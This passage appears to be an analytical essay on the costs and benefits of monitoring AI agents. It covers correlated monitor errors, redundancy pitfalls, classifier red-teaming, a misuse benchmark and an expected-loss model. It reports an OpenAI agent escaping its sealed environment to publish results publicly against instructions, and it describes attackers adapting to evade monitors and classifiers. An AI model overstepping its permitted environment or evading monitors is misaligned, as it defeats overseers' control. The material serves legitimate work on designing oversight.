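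In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened substantially more often if the models were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. They acknowledge that the measure has a weakness, since some wrong answers are nearly right and accurate models may both prefer those for that reason alone.

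The measure also doesn't apply directly to monitors. Two models can give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, but two monitors that both miss a harmful case necessarily give the same verdict. For monitors, the useful figure is how often they miss the same cases.

Two studies from 2026 come closer to this by examining panels of language models that usually judge which of two answers is better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine judges gave about as much information as two independent ones. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference, and no way of weighting the votes could fix this, because the votes did not contain the missing information.

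*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for this "effective" number is:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, 100 are equivalent to 4.8, and no number is equivalent to more than five. The study found that using a different model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. A company that buys its second monitor from another AI developer has probably reduced these errors somewhat, but it can't assume they are gone.

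Judging which answer is better is partly a matter of taste, so the overlap may differ for a monitor that looks for stolen passwords. None of these studies gives a β for monitors in use.

On the evidence from 2025, stronger models' mistakes overlap more, but they also make fewer mistakes, which can outweigh the greater overlap. Suppose two weak monitors each miss 20 percent of cases with a β of 0.3, and two strong ones each miss 5 percent with a β of 0.6. Both weak monitors miss the same case about 8 percent of the time, and both strong monitors about 3 percent. The strong pair is safer, but adding its second monitor cuts misses by only about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for the weak pair.

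### Other things that monitors share

Monitors built on different models can still fail together because of the systems and people around them. Only the supplier and cloud examples in this table describe real events.

| What the monitors share | How one fault reaches them all | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A bad CrowdStrike update crashed main and backup machines alike | A second supplier, or updates at different times |
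| Cloud | Google's 2025 outage also silenced some customers' own monitoring | A monitor hosted elsewhere |
| Training data | Two classifiers learn from the same public collection of attacks, and both miss a new kind | Test cases from a separate team |
| Log feed | An agent's transcript contains false output, and every monitor reads that transcript | A record from the operating system or network |
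| Reviewer | Two monitors raise alerts, and the same tired engineer dismisses both | A second person for serious alerts |

A shared log feed is easy to overlook because the monitors that read it can be very different. If the feed leaves out a run, all of them will miss it, even if each monitor is excellent.

### Sagan's argument about guards

In the beta-factor model, an extra monitor can be useless but never harmful, but Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, has argued that extra safeguards can make things worse. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire in three ways.

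First, the added component can itself cause the common failure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of an aircraft engine. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures are of this kind. If each engine had a 1 percent chance of failing and the aircraft could fly on any one engine, the chance of losing the aircraft would be 1 percent with one engine, 0.8 percent with two and 1.2 percent with three.

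A guard who secretly works for the attackers is like the engine that catches fire. The worry is realistic, since the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of the insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites. An AI monitor that holds keys or can rewrite commands poses the same danger if an attacker takes it over.

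Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, where people do less because they expect others to do the work. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suggests this is one reason more than 100 reviewers failed to notice that switches on NASA's Genesis spacecraft were upside down, though that is a guess about one case. The people who run monitoring software can shirk even though the software can't. For example, they might make a noisy monitor less sensitive because they expect another monitor to catch whatever it misses.

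The third is overcompensation, an organisation's version of the reliance effect. Sagan applies it to the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joints had two rubber seals. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that cold would stiffen the first seal. Managers at the company that made the boosters had supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals, so the backup they had relied on when they agreed to launch had a common-cause failure.

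### When more guards do help

Sagan showed that extra guards could reduce security, but not that they usually do. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) points out that the result depends heavily on the assumed numbers, for which there were no public data. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

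| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The first column implies that having six guards is worse than having no extra guards, which is hard to reconcile with the many facilities that employ large guard forces. Even in that column, a second guard helps.

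Bunn adds that a larger force can handle a traitor better. One traitor among five guards who face three attackers could be decisive, but one among 20 probably would not be. With more guards, a site can also require two people for any dangerous task. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, likewise argues that an earlier article overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Infiltration by insiders made security decline as the guard force grew, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline, but it left the system more exposed to the other problems. The simulation is built from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that they are consistent but not how strong the effects are in reality. In the simulation, security fell because the facility kept hiring guards while its capacity to vet them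 stayed the same. A company that adds a monitor every quarter but has one person to check suppliers is in a similar position.

Of the three problems, the risk that an added safeguard will itself cause harm is the easiest to control with AI monitors. A company can install a monitor that has no keys and can't change traffic, whereas any guard it hires would be physically able to help attackers.

### What real diversity requires

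Knight and Leveson concluded that designers should not rely on chance to make programs different. Hardware engineers look for ways all their components could fail together, then change the design to remove them. Similarly, a company with one monitor could find out what that monitor misses and choose a second one that catches those cases.

A second monitor with a lower overall detection rate may be the better choice if it catches more of the cases the first one misses. Suppose the first monitor misses 100 of 1,000 harmful test cases. Monitor B catches 900 of the 1,000, but only 65 of those 100. Monitor C catches 600 of the 1,000, but catches 80 of those 100. Adding B leaves 35 cases undetected, while adding C leaves 20.

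A monitor like C usually has to look at different evidence. If the first monitor is a language model that reads the agent's transcript, the second could be fixed rules about which files changed and which addresses the agent contacted. An attacker's clever wording might fool any number of language models but would have no effect on a rule that blocks uploads to unknown addresses. At the European Commission, for instance, unusual activity in the cloud accounts revealed the theft through Trivy. Rules also miss some attacks, such as a harmful message sent to an approved address, but a model that reads the message might catch that.

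Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. This makes it more affordable to diversify rule-based monitors, which are ordinary programs. But if one model writes all the versions, its typical mistakes become another shared cause of failure.

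A second monitor also has drawbacks. In the earlier example with 10 harmful actions among 100,000, one monitor caught nine and raised about 2,000 false alarms. If a second monitor of the same quality can raise an alert on its own, the pair will catch between nine and ten, and false alarms could rise to nearly 4,000. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms, but the pair would then catch fewer harmful actions than either monitor alone. More interruptions also give people more reason to get around the checks. Norman observes that the workers who prop open locked doors are often the most dedicated ones, because they want to get the job done.

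The biggest drawback of a second monitor may be the access it needs. A company can limit what the second monitor sees by sending it only the cases that the first one flagged. This is a good way to weed out false alarms, but the second monitor can't catch what the first one missed unless it also examines the traffic that looked harmless, which is nearly all of it. If another company runs the second monitor, there is also another copy of the prompts, another set of logins and another supplier that someone could break into.

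A second monitor that looks at different evidence can sometimes avoid this. One that receives only file names and network addresses never sees the prompts, though file names can be revealing too. The company could also give the second monitor a random sample of the runs the first one didn't flag. A 5 percent sample would let it catch at most 5 percent of the first monitor's misses, too few to rely on for protection. Over a few months, though, the sample could show the company what kinds of cases the first monitor misses and whether a second monitor with full access would be worth having.

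## Weighing what monitoring prevents against what it adds

A monitor is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. Prevented harm is harder to count, because nobody sees an attack that didn't happen. But AI developers have published a good deal about what their monitors catch, and some of it is strong evidence that monitoring works.

### Accounts banned and operations stopped

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Anthropic had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months. These totals are a poor measure of harm prevented, because Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve or for breaking other terms of service.

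The bans also include mistakes. About 398,000 users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is 0.4 percent of all bans but 11 percent of the appeals. If Anthropic was wrong just as often about users who didn't appeal, it made about 1.2 million mistakes. The real number is probably well below that, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

The child-safety figures are more informative. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Most came from comparing uploads with known abuse images, but 2,018 came from a classifier that recognises images not yet on any list, which simple matching would have missed.

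Anthropic's monitoring also finds hackers. For a study of attackers' methods, Anthropic selected 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and knew enough about to analyse thoroughly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable operations the company stopped from December 2025 to August 2026, several of which had already done serious damage.

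| Who was using Claude | What they had done |
|---|---|
| An espionage group linked to Russia | Copied mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
| Criminals linked to ShinyHunters | Taken more than a terabyte from one technology company, including millions of payment card records |
| A Chinese-speaking espionage group | Targeted about 50 organisations and copied student data from an education company |
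| A French-speaking hacktivist | Copied about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform |

In these cases, Anthropic's bans could prevent only what the attackers would have done next. Some attackers were very fast. One of the ShinyHunters groups went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud in about three hours. Others were hard to spot because they used AI keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made their requests appear to come from those customers. The hacktivist did this for a month.

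A banned attacker can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI publishes similar case studies, including ten in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A later report with the same title, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that these operations seldom stay on one platform and may use several AI models. A ban therefore slows some attackers without stopping them, and a monitor at one company covers only part of their activity.

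Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but the result would have been the same if Anthropic's monitors had missed the hacking. Fable had also been on sale for less than three months when the period ended.

### What safety classifiers block and what they cost

A classifier that can stop an answer while the model is still writing it avoids the problem of late bans. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector that needs very little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a language model that needs more compute. The system then combines the two scores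 to decide whether to refuse.

The original version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The new system needs 3.5 percent of the computing that its predecessor used for classification. If that predecessor cost about as much as the original version, the new system adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running the model.

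Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. For a service with a million queries a day, that is 500 refusals a day. Some of those queries may have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05 percent.

Anthropic tested the protection by paying people to attack the system, and they made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours. Only one attack counted as high-risk, meaning it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and no attack did this for all eight.

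The new system had one high-risk failure in 198,000 attempts, while its predecessor had 13 in 695,000. At the predecessor's rate, testers would expect between three and four failures in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. So the new system is probably better, but one failure is too few to be sure. Failures per attempt can also be misleading, because an attacker who finds a working method can reuse it. The time needed to find such a method may be a better measure, and the single high-risk attack took 30 hours.

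Cunningham and colleagues also tested their low-compute detector alone on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, and about 1.4 percent succeeded. Using it with a small language model worked better than using either alone. These results are strong for such a narrow purpose. Fraud and data theft are harder to monitor for, because a harmful request can look exactly like ordinary business.

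### What OpenAI found by watching its own agents

OpenAI has used monitoring to find problems that its tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access and watched what the model did. In one case, it was told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it got out of its sealed environment and published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reads the whole task so far instead of judging each action alone. This monitor can pause a task for the user to review.

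OpenAI took the public post down quickly, but other people had already used the idea in their own work. Their use of it did no harm, since the post was about a faster way to train a small model. If the model had published a customer's records, taking them down would not have undone the damage.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier failures with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every program the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out before running. The result would look somewhat worse if that command were rated by what it could have done instead of what it did. The replays also can't reproduce the original conditions exactly, and the model doesn't misbehave every time.

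This kind of monitoring uses far more computing than Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts it at roughly 20 percent of the computing used to run the models being watched. OpenAI limits this by starting with checks that need little computing, as Anthropic does. In October, OpenAI listed four layers of automatic checks that run before a person responds. But the later layers have to read long records of an agent's work, while a weapons classifier judges one conversation at a time.

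The response also takes time. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. Its 30-minute limit for pausing the work starts when the alert is issued, so an agent could continue for an hour after the discovery. That is fast enough to stop a slow campaign, but a single harmful command would have finished long before.

### Detection rates in a 2026 benchmark

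Developers' reports cover only the cases they found and chose to publish. A benchmark, a fixed set of test cases, can also count the cases a monitor misses. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated agent transcripts. Some contained a harmful project split into innocent-looking requests, and others had a harmful instruction hidden in something the agent read.

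When each monitor was allowed to flag up to 10 percent of harmless cases, most flagged between 78 and 96 percent of the split-up projects. But that false positive rate is too high for many companies. It would produce 9,900 false alarms on the 99,000 harmless runs in the earlier example.

Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the flag was timely, meaning that it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the harmful goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions gave a timely flag on only 33 to 50 percent of the split-up projects. They flagged most of the others too early, while the agent was still doing preparatory work that caused no direct harm.

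An early flag is better than a late one because it leaves plenty of time to prevent the harm. But a reviewer who opens the case that early will find little wrong and may well dismiss the flag. One monitor flagged 93 percent of the projects, 50 percent of them at the right time. Its real value is somewhere between those figures, depending on what reviewers do with early flags.

A monitor's performance also depends heavily on what it examines. One monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation did barely better than chance at detecting instructions hidden in text the agent read. When Pramod and colleagues had it judge the agent's actions instead, it flagged 99.7 percent of cases and was on time for 95 percent.

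A single AI model wrote the agents' replies and the simulated tool results, so real traffic may be harder to judge. The benchmark also doesn't test monitors against people trying to get past them, and Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score is no evidence of protection against such people.

### The condition for a net benefit

To compare these benefits with the risks of a monitor, a company can put both in terms of expected loss, the average amount it would lose in a year. A possible loss of $10 million with a 1 percent yearly chance adds $100,000. A monitor lowers the total expected loss if:

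λL[1 − (1 + r)(1 − d)] > compromise + data exposure + outage + running cost

- λ (lambda) is the number of harmful incidents there would be each year without the monitor, and L is the average loss from each. Multiplied together, they give the yearly harm.
- d is the detection rate, counting only the cases in which someone can act on the alert in time.
- r is the reliance effect, written as the increase in harmful incidents because people trust the monitor. If r is 0.25, there are a quarter more incidents.
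- The right-hand side is the expected yearly loss from attacks on the monitor, leaks of the data it holds and outages it causes, plus the cost of running it. Harmless work that the monitor blocks by mistake belongs with the outages.

The left-hand side is the yearly harm the monitor prevents. Without the monitor, the yearly harm is λL. With it, people's reliance raises the harm to λL(1 + r), and the monitor fails to prevent a share 1 − d of that, leaving λL(1 + r)(1 − d). Subtracting this from λL gives the left-hand side.

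If a monitor flags 80 percent of harmful cases but the company can stop only three-quarters of those in time, the restriction on d lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6. A late alert that still limits a loss, as the European Commission's did, should count as a fraction of a case.

The formula leaves out what a company learns from monitoring. OpenAI used the failures it saw to write better tests and train a safer model, which presumably prevented incidents that a monitor would otherwise have had to catch. A company may also need some monitoring to estimate λ at all, because it can't count incidents that nobody notices.

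### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company expects $2.0 million of harm a year from misuse and mistakes by its AI agents. It considers a monitor that it expects to increase harmful incidents by 25 percent (r = 0.25) and that would prevent 60 percent of the resulting harm (d = 0.6). Half of the original harm would remain (1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5), so the monitor would save $1.0 million a year.

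But the company expects the monitor to add yearly losses of $0.4 million from compromise, $0.3 million from exposed data and $0.2 million from outages. That leaves a net gain of $0.1 million a year. The table shows how easily the result changes.

| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Added losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0m | $0.9m | Gain of $0.1m |
| r rises to 0.5 | $0.8m | $0.9m | Loss of $0.1m |
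| r rises to 0.375 | $0.9m | $0.9m | Break-even |
| d falls to 0.56 | $0.9m | $0.9m | Break-even |
| Losses from compromise fall by half | $1.0m | $0.7m | Gain of $0.3m |

Although the monitor prevents $1.0 million of harm, it also adds some, and once the company counts both, a drop of four percentage points in d eliminates the net gain. Few companies could measure d that precisely, and they would know even less about r.

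The last row is the most useful for someone designing a monitor. Halving the losses from compromise, perhaps by moving the provider keys out of the gateway, is worth as much here as raising d from 0.6 to 0.68. The company can move the keys once and check that it has done so, but it may have to keep working to maintain a higher detection rate.

The example sets the running cost of monitoring at zero. If the company spent $500,000 a year on computing for its agents, monitoring at OpenAI's 20 percent would cost $100,000 and cancel the entire gain, as could a single reviewer's salary.

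r can also be negative. Employees who know that someone is watching may misuse the system less, and attackers may choose an easier target. If the number of incidents fell by 10 percent instead of rising by 25 percent, the monitor would prevent $1.28 million of harm. Which effect is larger probably depends on who causes the harm. Fear of discovery can deter a dishonest employee, but it does nothing to stop an honest developer from giving an agent too many permissions.

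### Three designs compared

The same formula can compare different monitor designs. The gateway in the table below is the monitor from the example, which checks all traffic inline, holds the provider keys and keeps logs. The reviewer is a language model that reads copies of the traffic out of band and deletes them after a day. The rules are a short, fixed list on the customer's own machine that blocks, for instance, uploads to unknown addresses. As before, all the numbers are invented, the yearly harm is $2.0 million and the running cost is zero.

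| | Gateway | Reviewer | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| r | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Harm prevented | $1.0m | $0.5m | $0.32m |
| Loss from compromise | $0.4m | $0.1m | $0.05m |
| Loss from exposed data | $0.3m | $0.1m | None |
| Loss from outages and blocked work | $0.2m | None | $0.05m |
| Net gain | $0.1m | $0.3m | $0.22m |

**Detection.** The gateway has the highest d because it sees everything and can stop an action before it happens. The reviewer may recognise just as many cases, but it can only raise an alarm, so it prevents much of a fraud only when the fraud lasts weeks, and little of a theft that takes five minutes. Deleting the copies after a day also stops the reviewer from connecting requests made a week apart. The rules act immediately, but only on cases that somebody anticipated.

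The estimates of reliance (r) are the weakest in the table. They assume that people trust a list of ten rules less than a language model that seems to understand their work, because anyone can read the list and see what it doesn't cover. If people trusted the rules as much as the gateway, r for the rules would be 0.25. There would be a quarter more incidents and the rules would stop a fifth of them, so they would prevent no harm overall.

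**Compromise.** Whoever takes over the gateway gets its keys and can rewrite its traffic. Anthropic's September report describes several attackers who took AI keys from companies that ran LiteLLM. The reviewer has no keys and can't change anything, although an intruder could read the copies and suppress alerts. An attacker who controls the customer's machine can switch off the rules, but by then already has most of what they protect. Because the list of rules is fixed, it needs no automatic updates that an attacker could poison, but it slowly goes out of date.

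The reviewer's store exposes less data than a gateway that keeps logs for 30 days, because it holds only one day's traffic. This difference matters less if a thief keeps access for weeks. The rules don't send data anywhere.

**Outages.** If the reviewer breaks, work continues without monitoring. If the gateway fails, every application behind it stops. A bad rule blocks some work on the machines that have it, but it shouldn't crash them if the program that applies the rules runs outside the operating system's kernel. Part of CrowdStrike's software runs inside the kernel.

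The reviewer does best in this example, but the order depends on how much harm there is to prevent. If the added losses stay the same, none of the three is worth having when the yearly harm is below about $0.6 million. The rules are best from there to about $1.1 million, the reviewer from there to $2.8 million, and the gateway above that. A small company whose agents only draft emails might therefore need a few rules or nothing, while a bank whose agents move money could justify a gateway despite its risks. The bank's gateway would also be a more attractive target, which would increase its added losses and raise the level of harm at which it becomes the best choice.

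Running costs could also change the ranking. The reviewer is only $80,000 ahead of the rules, and it is probably the most expensive option to run, because a language model has to read all the traffic and people have to respond to its alerts.

Using the reviewer and the rules together may be better than any single design. If their misses were independent, the pair would have a d of 0.52 and, with an r of 0.25, would prevent $0.8 million of harm and add $0.3 million in losses, for a net gain of $0.5 million. But misses are often correlated. If the rules caught only cases that the reviewer would have stopped, the net gain would be $0.2 million, less than for the reviewer alone. So a company should find out which cases the rules catch that the reviewer misses before counting on the $0.5 million gain.

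### When opponents adapt

The formula treats d as a fixed number, which is reasonable for accidents because an agent that deletes the wrong folder isn't trying to evade the monitor. But people trying to evade the monitor will look for whatever it misses.

Cunningham and colleagues saw this happen with an earlier version of their classifier. In 569,000 attempts, no participant in the paid testing programme found a method that got detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions. Expert testers outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The Russian-linked espionage group in Anthropic's report automated this kind of work against ordinary security products. Its AI agents checked whether those products detected its malware and rebuilt any detected malware until the products missed it.

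If attackers reduced the detection rate d from 0.6 to 0.5 within a year, the monitor in the example would go from a gain of $0.1 million to a loss of $0.15 million. The company should therefore use the detection rate it expects over the monitor's whole life rather than the one it measured on the first day. It should also repeat the measurement with new attacks.

Adapting also takes attackers time and skill. A method that takes 30 hours to find will put off people with less of either, so the number of attempts may fall even as the remaining ones become harder to detect. Developers improve their monitors too, and Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each operation it stopped. But AI is making it easier to search for weaknesses, and it isn't clear whether this helps attackers or developers more.

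An attacker may also disable the monitor instead of avoiding it, and d is then zero until someone notices. Any safety estimate that assumes an intact monitor doesn't hold during that time.

### When rare losses dominate the average

If the $0.4 million expected loss from compromise comes from a 2 percent yearly chance of losing $20 million, the company has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a compromise. By then, its managers might believe the monitor gains the company $0.5 million a year.

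If the true chance is 3 percent, the expected loss is $0.6 million and the monitor loses money on average. Telling 2 percent from 3 percent would take roughly a thousand years of the company's own records, or one year of honest records from a thousand similar companies. No such records exist for AI monitors, so the company can only guess at the figure that decides the result.

Rare losses can also distort d. Suppose half of the $2.0 million yearly harm comes from 100 small incidents that cost $10,000 each, and half from a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs $100 million. A monitor prevents 90 percent of the small incidents but would have only a 30 percent chance of preventing the disaster. If the company counts every case equally, the detection rate is about 90 percent, but if it weights cases by loss, d is 0.6. If the monitor could do nothing about the disaster, d would be 0.45, and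 the $0.1 million gain would become a loss of about $0.28 million. The detection rate in tests that give every case equal weight would barely change.

For the largest harms, the result of the calculation depends mostly on the starting assumptions. Anthropic's weapons classifier is meant to prevent events that might never happen even without it. If it removes a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, it is worth $10 million a year, but if the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is worth only $1 million. Nobody can say which figure is closer. Using the classifier still seems sensible because it costs little and refuses very few harmless requests, so it doesn't need to prevent much to be worthwhile.

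Averages also treat a certain loss of $0.4 million a year as equal to a 2 percent yearly chance of losing $20 million. For a company that a $20 million loss would bankrupt, the 2 percent chance is much worse. People buy fire insurance for this reason, although on average they pay more than they get back. Similarly, a company might accept a monitor that loses a little money on average if it makes ruin less likely, or reject one that gains a little but could itself cause ruin. Comparing the worst loss each design could cause, as well as the averages, shows this risk. A gateway's worst case might be losing every key and a month of prompts at once, a far larger loss than a short list of local rules could cause.

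### When other people bear the cost

The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, so the total can be positive even when a monitor makes some people worse off. In the worked example, suppose the company gets $0.8 million of the $1.0 million benefit and its customers get the rest. The company bears the cost of outages and half the losses from compromise, a total of $0.4 million, so its net gain is $0.4 million. The customers bear the other half and all the losses from data exposure, a total of $0.5 million, so their net loss is $0.3 million. The Overall gain is still $0.1 million, but the customers would be right to object.

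Customers with bargaining power can change this. After businesses objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule, the company worked with more than 100 of them on its option for customer-held storage, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who use it pay their cloud provider for the storage and receive the alerts themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they now have to staff the alert queue. A large bank already has people for this, but a small clinic may not. If nobody reads the clinic's alerts, its d is close to zero however good the detection is.

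Individual users have less influence. The 42,000 people whose bans Anthropic reversed lost access for a time so that Anthropic could stop others. Some of them may have depended on Claude for their work, and Anthropic's accounts don't include any losses this caused them.

A company can also have too little reason to monitor. It pays for the monitoring, but most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise be harmed by fraud or cyberattacks, and they are usually strangers to the company. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not pass on the cost of its expanded monitoring to customers. A company that counted only its own gains and losses might not spend that money, even where monitoring is clearly worthwhile for society as a whole.

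Keeping a separate total for each group would show who loses, but it wouldn't compensate them. A contract requiring the company to pay for any customer data its monitor leaked would do more. In the example, the company would then bear the $0.3 million of data exposure itself. It would still gain $0.1 million from the monitor, and it would have a reason to store less data.
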